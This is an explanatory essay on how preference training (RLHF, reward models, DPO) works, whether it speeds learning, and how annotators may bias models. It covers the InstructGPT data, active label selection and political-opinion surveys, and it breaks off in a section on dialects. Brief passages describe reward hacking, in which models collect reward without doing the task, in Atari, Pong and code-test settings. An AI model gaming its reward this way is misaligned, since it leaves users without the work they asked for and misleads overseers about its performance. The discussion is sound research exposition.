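# Does training AI on human preferences speed up learning at the cost of bias and ethical misalignment?

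## How models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. Developers show people several answers to the same question, fit a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. RLHF is one form of preference training, which covers every method that adjusts a model using judgements of which output is better. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both depend heavily on preference data.

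The claim that preference training speeds up learning but introduces bias and ethical misalignment combines several separate claims. Understanding how the training works makes it easier to tell them apart.

### Why developers wanted a learned reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward is the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg and cleaning a table as examples of tasks that have no such score. A designer can write down a rough substitute, but the system will often maximise it without doing what the designer wanted.

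"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained systems on a reward learned from human choices. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the system trained on that reward. This suited tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand, from about an hour of feedback. Asking a person for every reward would have taken far too much of people's time, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward, people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions.

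The difficulty is worse in language. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply, where no one can state the criteria for funniness precisely enough to optimise them. People are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the reason for training on human preferences. Lambert and colleagues warn that developers took the optimisation methods from control problems, where success has a clear meaning, and applied them to language with little change, although what people value in a text is often vague.

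### From predicting text to imitating demonstrations

Take one prompt through the process: "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences."

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it to assign high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. This makes the model good at predicting text, but not necessarily at helping users. Fortune (2022) explained that GPT-3, a pretrained model from OpenAI, might respond to a request like the one about the moon landing by writing more phrases of the same kind. If the prompt came from a worksheet, similar requests about gravity and evolution would be a plausible continuation. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch, because the model was trained to match the statistics of text when the user wants an explanation.

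The standard fix comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators to write and compare outputs. The annotators wrote answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 training prompts. For a prompt about the moon landing, an annotator might write three plain sentences about a rocket, two astronauts and their footprints. The developers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations.

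Training a model to imitate example answers makes it much more useful, because it then answers a question instead of adding more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. But the model copies good answers without being taught what makes them good, and a person has to write each example. In the later steps, people choose between answers instead of writing them.

### Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

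The instruction-tuned model then produces several answers to the prompt. Suppose answer A is short and mentions the rocket and the footprints, while answer B is more detailed and mentions the lunar module. Annotators say which they prefer. To gather comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had each annotator rank four to nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Their comparison set covered 33,000 prompts.

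The annotators who compared responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They were mostly judging responses to requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, written r. Developers usually fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 that ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two scores:

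P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Equal scores mean an even split, a gap of 1 between scores means about 73–27, and a gap of 2.2 means about 90–10.

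For each comparison in the data, the training loss is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which is small when the preferred answer already has a much higher score and large when the order is wrong. Now let 60 of every 100 annotators choose A. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6. Solving for d gives

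d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

A 60–40 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. Only the gap matters, because adding 10 to both scores would not change any predicted choice.

Converting choices into scores hides how much people disagree. A score gap of 0.41 could come from a crowd in which everyone is unsure but leans slightly towards A, or from one in which sixty people firmly want A and forty firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as noise around one shared scale. With many candidate answers and enough data, the scores rank each answer by its Borda score, the average rate at which it beats the others. The model also makes a mistaken choice almost impossible once the gap is large enough, but real annotators make mistakes at a steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

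In practice, the reward model is itself a language model with its final layer changed to output a single number. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted the choices of new people by splitting the annotators into five groups and holding out one group at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the held-out annotators. Accuracy could not have been much higher because the annotators often disagreed with each other.

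### Optimising the policy

The last step uses the reward model to train the language model. During this step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base model is the instruction-tuned model before this step.

The developers' aim is high reward without straying too far from the base model. For a prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

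average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where y is a response drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when policy and base model agree and grows as they part. This term is the KL penalty. The number β is the tilt strength, in the notation of Halpern and colleagues: a larger β makes the penalty cheaper and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. (Many papers, including the one on InstructGPT, use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse.)

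The penalty is useful because the reward model was trained on answers typical of the base model, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike those answers. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the penalty and collecting terms turns the objective into (1/β) ln Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*). The policy π affects only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

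The policy's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled. If the base model gave A and B equal probability, the odds of A over B become 1.5 to the power β. At β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the two answers' combined probability, which matches the annotators' split. With the same annotator preferences, A's share rises to about 88% at β = 5 and about 98% at β = 10.

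The result also depends on the base model's initial probabilities. If the base model had favoured B by four to one, A would overtake B only once β passed about 3.4. An answer with zero probability under the base model stays at zero however high its reward, because the formula only reweights answers the base model can already produce.

All of this is an idealisation, most useful for understanding training. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Early models in Meta's LLaMA family had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^225 different 50-token strings, so no one computes the sum. Ouyang and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes an answer to the moon-landing prompt, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the score, then makes small changes to the network so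 that answers with higher net scores become more likely. The process then repeats with another of the 31,000 prompts.

Real training differs from the formula in several ways:

- It learns only from answers that the policy happens to produce, so an excellent but rare answer may never get a push.
- One set of parameters serves every prompt, and a change that helps with the moon landing can alter the replies to something else.
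- Developers stop when they choose to, usually well short of any optimum.
- They also add terms that the formula lacks. The main InstructGPT models mixed in ordinary text prediction, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on some standard language tests.

The closed form shows the direction in which a given reward pushes the model and where unlimited optimisation of that reward would end. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly training moves towards that point and whether it gets there.

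### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

Developers can use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers to the moon-landing prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the chosen answer scores higher, on average, than about 94% of the answers the model would give, but the model has to write sixteen answers for every reply. Best-of-N is also useful in research because it leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. If the chosen answers get worse by some outside standard as N grows, researchers can attribute the decline to the reward model, since no reinforcement learning was involved.

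Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the closed form for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = (1/β) × ln(π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term, including the uncomputable Z(x), cancels. Developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the policy. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the base model and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. In tests of sentiment, summarisation and dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook,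 presents DPO as a way to avoid the difficulty of training a reliable reward model. DPO does avoid that engineering problem, but a reward is still implicit in the policy, and the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the annotators' choices.

### Where human comparisons enter in 2026

InstructGPT is a clear example because people supplied nearly all of the guidance. Current models learn from a wider mix of guidance. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should act. Anthropic still uses human comparisons, and lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

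AI systems make comparisons too. In an earlier version of its constitutional method, Anthropic had a model choose the more harmless answer according to written principles, without using human data on harmlessness. The newer constitution is also used to generate synthetic training data, including response rankings, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). Anthropic has also experimented with training that doesn't compare answers, using documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably to train Claude.

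Models can also be trained on rewards that a program can check. If the task is to write code that passes a set of tests, nobody has to judge which of two attempts is better. These rewards can fail through reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's system card devotes a section to this problem.

The card gives no proportions for crowd work, so it does not show how much of Claude's behaviour comes from human choices. An experiment on a model trained purely by RLHF is therefore evidence about one part of a current model's training, and is probably a weaker guide to the whole model than it was in 2022. The formulas apply to current models better than the experiments do, because the same Bradley–Terry loss can be used whether an AI system or a person does the ranking.

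### Speed, bias and ethical misalignment

The claim that preference training speeds up learning is incomplete without a baseline, such as writing more demonstrations or designing a reward by hand. It also needs a measure of speed, since hours of human work, number of comparisons and amount of computing can give different results. A good test would start two methods from the same model, give them the same budget, and measure how soon each reaches the same target. The reward model's own score cannot be the target, because training raises it by design and it may keep rising after the model's answers have stopped improving.

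Bias is a systematic deviation from a standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, each of which implies a different standard. If annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the standard is the designers' own view. If they provide evidence, the standard is the facts, or what some community actually believes. If they have authority as representatives of the public, it matters whether they are representative. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly their annotators and researchers.

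Once researchers have a standard for measuring bias, they still need to find where the bias enters. It may be present in the annotators' choices. It may be absent from those choices but appear in the reward model, which is built on a language model with biases of its own. Or it may be slight in both and grow as β rises. Researchers can check these possibilities by comparing the choices with the standard, the reward model with the choices, and the policy with the base model. The source matters because hiring different annotators will not by itself remove a bias that the reward model took from the underlying language model. Researchers also need to measure bias before preference training, so that they can distinguish bias the training introduces from bias it fails to remove. InstructGPT, for example, showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs.

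Ethical misalignment means behaviour that satisfies the training signal but fails a moral standard stated independently of that signal. Annotators' ratings alone can neither establish it nor rule it out. A researcher has to name the standard, for instance that a model should not deceive the person it is advising, and then show that behaviour that violates it earns a good score. The signal and the standard can differ by design. During InstructGPT's training, the developers prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they told annotators to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". This difference could have led to misalignment, but establishing whether it did requires examining the model's behaviour.

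The phrase "at the cost of" implies that whatever makes preference training fast also causes bias and misalignment, so that removing these harms would mean giving up some speed. But preference training might be fast and biased for unrelated reasons. The experiments that best test the link change either the speed or the harms and measure both.

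## What it means for preference training to speed up learning

"Faster" can refer to at least four savings:

- Annotators make fewer comparisons before the model reaches a given standard.
- Training takes less computation to reach that standard.
- A smaller model earns the same ratings as a larger one, so every later answer costs less to produce.
- Developers spend less effort writing a reward by hand.

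Experiments since 2017 give fairly good evidence that preference training reduces the comparisons, model size and design effort needed. The evidence on computation is mixed, because preference training adds a stage that other methods don't have.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested learned rewards on eight simulated robotics problems and seven Atari games that already had a reward, which they hid from the system. This let them compare training on the true reward, on people's comparisons of clips, and on artificial comparisons that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. Contractors took three to five seconds over each comparison, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

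On the robotics problems, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, but it was less stable. Human comparisons were between 50% and 100% as useful as artificial ones, depending on the task. The Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons per game, results ranged from better than training on the true reward to failure. In Qbert, the system did not learn to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

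Training sometimes worked better with the learned reward than with the true one. In Enduro, a racing game, the system has to pass other cars, which random driving rarely achieves. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing, so the system had something to learn from much earlier. It outperformed the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score and did about as well as a different algorithm trained on that score. For a simulated robot called Ant, contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Their comparisons worked better than artificial ones generated from the true reward, even though that reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright. In both cases people rewarded partial progress, which the designers' reward did poorly or not at all.

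Preference training mainly reduced the number of human judgements needed. Christiano and colleagues reported in the conference version of their paper that people judged about 0.1% of the system's interactions. The system still needed its full experience of the game, so the learned reward did little to reduce computation. A day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so even free labels would have cut the total by only about 60%.

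The method also depended on collecting new comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only from the system's early, clumsy behaviour, and its scores captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, repeating the same volley indefinitely.

In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined preferences with demonstrations on nine games. Imitation alone doesn't reward a system for playing better than its demonstrators. The combination beat pure imitation in seven games and reached superhuman scores in two without using the games' own rewards, though the researchers also found some reward hacking.

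### Smaller models with higher ratings

Preference training can make a small language model outperform a much larger one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating summaries from the posts' own writers and then by RLHF on 64,832 comparisons between summaries. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

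Part of this gain came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of their lead over models trained by imitation. With length corrected for, annotators still preferred the preference-trained model's summaries at that size to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The experiment does not show whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. The imitation models learned from summaries Reddit users had already written, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of supervised annotator time. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test a model trained on an equal amount of carefully written summaries but could not afford to collect them. Reinforcement learning also took a lot of computation, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

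More labels brought diminishing returns. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add a little over three points.

Ouyang and colleagues found an even larger gap in model size with general requests than had been found with summaries. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model does less than a hundredth of the computation per token, which makes it much cheaper to run.

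Preference training does not explain all of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, because InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations and GPT-3 had not. A cleaner test compares two models of the same size trained on the same demonstrations. At 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT to the demonstration-only model about 73% of the time. That gain is substantial, though much less dramatic than a hundredfold difference in size.

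How cheap the training looks depends on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine performing 10^15 operations a second:

| Training for the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward model | 60 | 1.6% |

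Reinforcement learning used about twelve times as much computation as imitation, but less than pretraining a larger model would. Ouyang and colleagues called further investment in alignment cost-effective relative to pretraining larger models.

### Rater approval and ability

The people who judged InstructGPT were either contractors who had supplied its training data or others from the same vendors who had supplied none and had not taken the screening test. Both groups preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. It could still have learned preferences that such contractors share, including one for answers that look helpful.

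Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their choice of prompts had favored InstructGPT. Customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results were much the same on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

Results are more mixed on tests that do not rely on overall preference. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Annotators judged this too, but they were checking for a specific fault rather than giving a general impression. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. InstructGPT also remained behind GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD, even after the developers mixed ordinary text prediction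 back into training.

The main comparison therefore shows that the small model quickly got better at giving answers that raters approve of. Approval may be close to what a developer wants if its customers need clear answers to everyday requests. But the comparison is poor evidence that the small model could translate, reason or recall facts as well as a model with over a hundred times its parameters.

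### Bringing out abilities or teaching them

One explanation for the speed is that preference training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. Eliciting an ability means getting the model to do more often something it already does some of the time, whereas teaching one means getting it to do something it would otherwise practically never have done.

For language models, several of the InstructGPT results suggest that preference training brings out abilities the model already has. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time once GPT-3 had a few well-chosen examples in its prompt. The examples changed none of GPT-3's parameters, so they can only have brought out existing abilities. In one published example, both models were asked what a list does in a piece of code. InstructGPT explained it, while GPT-3 produced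 multiple-choice options, but GPT-3 answered the question about half the time when researchers sampled it repeatedly. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages, although over 96% of its training data was in English. Preference training also used only 1.6% as much computation as pretraining, which leaves limited room to teach much that is new.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues for the same view using the closed-form solution, in which an answer with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after training. This argument is weaker than it seems, because language models give almost every string some probability, however small.

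Take an answer with a base probability of one in a million, and suppose all the other answers share a lower reward. Under the closed form, the rare answer reaches a probability of one half when

β × (its reward advantage) = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8

At β = 5, that requires an advantage of about 2.8, which corresponds to annotators preferring the answer 94% of the time. So under the formula, preference training can turn an answer the model almost never gives into its most likely one. Actual training is much more limited, because the rare answer will almost certainly never receive a reward. In a thousand attempts at the prompt, the policy has about a 0.1% chance of producing it even once.

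Researchers have tested the eliciting view most directly on mathematics, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@32 is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Training that raises the success rate to 60% increases pass@1 by 55 percentage points but pass@32 by only about 19, to nearly 100%. If the same training makes the model abandon an approach that occasionally solved some other problem, the base model can score higher than the trained one when both have many attempts.

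Yue and colleagues (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning made models more efficient at finding solutions without giving them new patterns of reasoning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that this often happens but treats the question as open. Other researchers found new strategies when they trained for long enough and periodically reset the policy. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, describes evidence on both sides.

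*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) adds evidence that reinforcement learning does more than elicit abilities a model already has. Applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the model solved problems it had previously missed in 32 attempts. Scores on six general tests stayed essentially unchanged, whereas imitation training lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. But the base model's pass@k predicted how well the trained model would do, which suggests that the gains still depended heavily on pretraining.

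These experiments rewarded correct answers to mathematical problems, which is different from rewarding answers that annotators prefer. In preference training, the KL penalty and early stopping usually keep the policy close to the base model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the label "reinforcement learning" matters less than whether training changes which behaviours the model can reach, for instance through search, interaction or new information. By that test, the InstructGPT procedure seems mostly to elicit capabilities the base model already had, because the policy writes an answer and receives only a score.

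In other settings, preference training can teach new behavior. Christiano and colleagues' robots started from random parameters, so they had no existing ability to do a backflip. They learned it through a great deal of practice, using a reward based on 900 comparisons. A language model needs much less practice because it has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. RLHF is therefore probably fast for language models because it elicits abilities they already have. Comparisons can quickly select among things a model sometimes does, but they are a slow way to give it knowledge it lacks.

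### Getting more from each comparison

Developers commonly choose pairs of answers without considering how much they will learn from each comparison. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that random pairs are often redundant when labels are scarce, and that adaptive selection does better. Annotation usually happens in large batches, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a bigger pool of answers and choosing the most informative pairs before sending any to annotators. The choice of annotator also matters, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select the comparison and the annotator together.

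The largest measured reduction in the number of comparisons needed comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the result of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, so the comparisons reflect the policy's current behaviour. Adding a small positive constant to each reward signal prevents the collapse in performance seen in earlier versions of this approach.

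The method also selects which pairs of answers to have labeled. For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen answers, and 100 small networks each predict the probability that one answer in a pair would be preferred to the other. The algorithm selects the pair with the greatest variance in those predictions. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero and a label would improve their predictions little. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label shows which half is wrong. On a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

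No people took part in the experiment that found the tenfold reduction in labels. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, supplied the comparisons and evaluated the final answers. The result therefore measures improvement as scored by that model, and human annotators may be less consistent. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 comparisons to a billion. The method also uses more computation to reduce the number of labels, since the policy writes sixteen answers to obtain one comparison.

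Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used outside tests of ability as well as preference. They collected answers from 30 open models, used a language model as the judge, and applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked best. With 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs, the trained model outperformed models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. Gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1, were as follows when each method used its full dataset:

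| How the method picks a pair | School mathematics | Average of four tests | Reward-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.024 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be good | +0.011 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely good, one likely bad | +0.055 | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Two established selection methods did worse than chance on the average of the four tests. Christiano and colleagues similarly found in 2017 that picking the most uncertain comparisons harmed performance on some tasks. Differences in how the studies used the selected pairs may explain why uncertainty did poorly here but helped in the DeepMind experiment. Melikidze and colleagues used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, and they suggest that a clear gap in quality gives it a less noisy signal. Asghari and colleagues used uncertain pairs to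 improve a reward model, then trained the policy largely on pairs that the reward model had scored far apart, so uncertain pairs may help train a reward model even if they are poor for training a policy directly.

The saving also depends on whether the labels train a policy or a reward model. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the reward models gained much less than the policies, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection. Generating and scoring answers from 30 models also took more computation at the start.

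Some methods need no new judgements. Melikidze and colleagues tested one that pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. With DPO, it had the highest average of any method, +0.137, but it did far worse than random pairs at training reward models, and its advantage shrank sharply under other training algorithms. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, avoids new annotation by taking prompts from an existing public dataset and using an open reward model to score the answers. When its developers used those prompts unfiltered, the model got noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

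## How annotators' preferences shift what a model says

Annotators' comparisons affect what a model says as well as how quickly it improves. If annotators share a taste or an opinion, the reward model can learn it and the policy can adopt it, even if no one intended this. Researchers have found shifts after training in models' political opinions, in how well they serve speakers of different dialects, and in how varied their writing is. They have had much less success showing that annotators caused these shifts.

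### Three senses of bias

People call a model biased for at least three reasons:

- Its answers are wrong in a consistent direction.
- Its answers differ from the views of some population.
- It treats one group of people worse than another.

A model can have one of these faults without the others. Suppose that 10% of adults in a country believe the moon landing was staged. A model that always says the landing happened doesn't match the country's views, but it is correct, and it is fair to every group if it answers everyone equally well. A model that says the landing was staged one time in ten matches the country's views but is wrong a tenth of the time. A third model might always be right but still be unfair, because it gives clearer explanations to people who write in standard English than to people who write in a dialect.

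An opinion survey can show that a model's answers differ from a population's views, but showing that the difference is a fault requires a further argument. For example, few developers would want a model to repeat a common mistake as often as the public does.

### What it takes to blame annotators

To attribute a shift to annotators, researchers need to measure the same model before and after preference training, since the model's leaning may come from pretraining or from the demonstrations. They also need to measure the annotators' own leanings separately from the model's. They have to rule out the written labelling instructions as the cause, because annotators who follow a rule will produce a shift that the developer asked for.

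None of the studies below meets all three conditions. Most meet the first at least partly, but fewer meet the second, because developers seldom publish much about the people they hire.

### The people who trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT's annotators are unusually well documented. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Around half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian and a third as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a degree. With so few replies, each respondent accounts for about five percentage points.

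The makeup of these groups can change quickly even within one company. Stiennon and colleagues reported that the annotators for OpenAI's earlier work on summaries were more likely to be white and American.

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly by how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers. Candidates labelled passages for sensitive content and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also scored each candidate's written answers to sensitive prompts. Because they could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

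Screened annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for unscreened annotators. Neither figure is much evidence about bias, because annotators who share a bias will agree more often. Most training comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so agreement on them could not be measured.

The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, religion or income. Because it didn't measure what the annotators believed, it only partly meets the second condition. The prompts could also have introduced bias. Early OpenAI customers wrote most of the prompts that annotators saw, and many of those customers came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

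### Political and social opinions

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of the American public, and of 60 groups within it, who chose that answer.

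Their measure of similarity for a question with N ordered answers is

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose there are four options, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that always picks the last is three steps away and scores 0.

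The averages for two OpenAI models were as follows. Davinci had only been pretrained, while text-davinci-003 had also gone through RLHF.

| Group of Americans | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
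| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model, text-davinci-003, was less similar than davinci to every group in the table, including liberals. But it was closer to liberals than to conservatives, while davinci was about equally close to both. People often cite this study as evidence that RLHF moved models towards liberals, which is true only in relative terms.

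Much of the fall probably came from the later model's certainty. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 0.99, and it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. Real groups are more divided. If a group splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that picks the majority's answer 99% of the time scores only 0.61, while a model that answers at random scores 0.90. Santurkar and colleagues found that on contentious topics text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answers among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Preference training tends to reduce such disagreement, since under the closed-form solution a high tilt strength can make a 60–40 preference nearly unanimous.

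The political lean also varied by topic, and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on some subjects, such as religion. AI21's feedback-tuned model stayed close to the pretrained models' pattern, so training on human feedback does not always produce the shift seen in OpenAI's models.

The study only roughly meets the before-and-after condition. The vendors published incomplete descriptions of their models, and OpenAI trained its tuned models on demonstrations as well as comparisons. The groups that these tuned models matched best, such as the well educated, resemble the annotators in the InstructGPT survey. Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that they had recovered the annotators' views, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models. The annotators' demographics also can't explain every gap. The survey found no annotators aged 65 or over,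 and the tuned models represented that age group poorly, but so did the pretrained models, which no annotator had influenced. The study also did not rule out labelling instructions as an explanation.

These scores describe models from 2022 and earlier, so they do not show the political lean of any model in use today. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of political bias in their newer models. Those tests examine written answers to political prompts, and their results cannot be compared with survey scores from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers would appear in ordinary conversation. The newer tests measure finished models, so they can show whether a lean remains but not whether annotators caused it. Reward models can acquire a political lean even when trained only on factual data, without any annotator expressing a political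 view.

### Dialects, languages and countries

Measuring a model at each stage of training gives a better idea of where a shift begins. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* with nine open models descended from Llama 2 and Mistral, including four finished chat models. For three of the four chat models, they could test the pretrained model, the version trained on demonstrations and the version trained on preferences.

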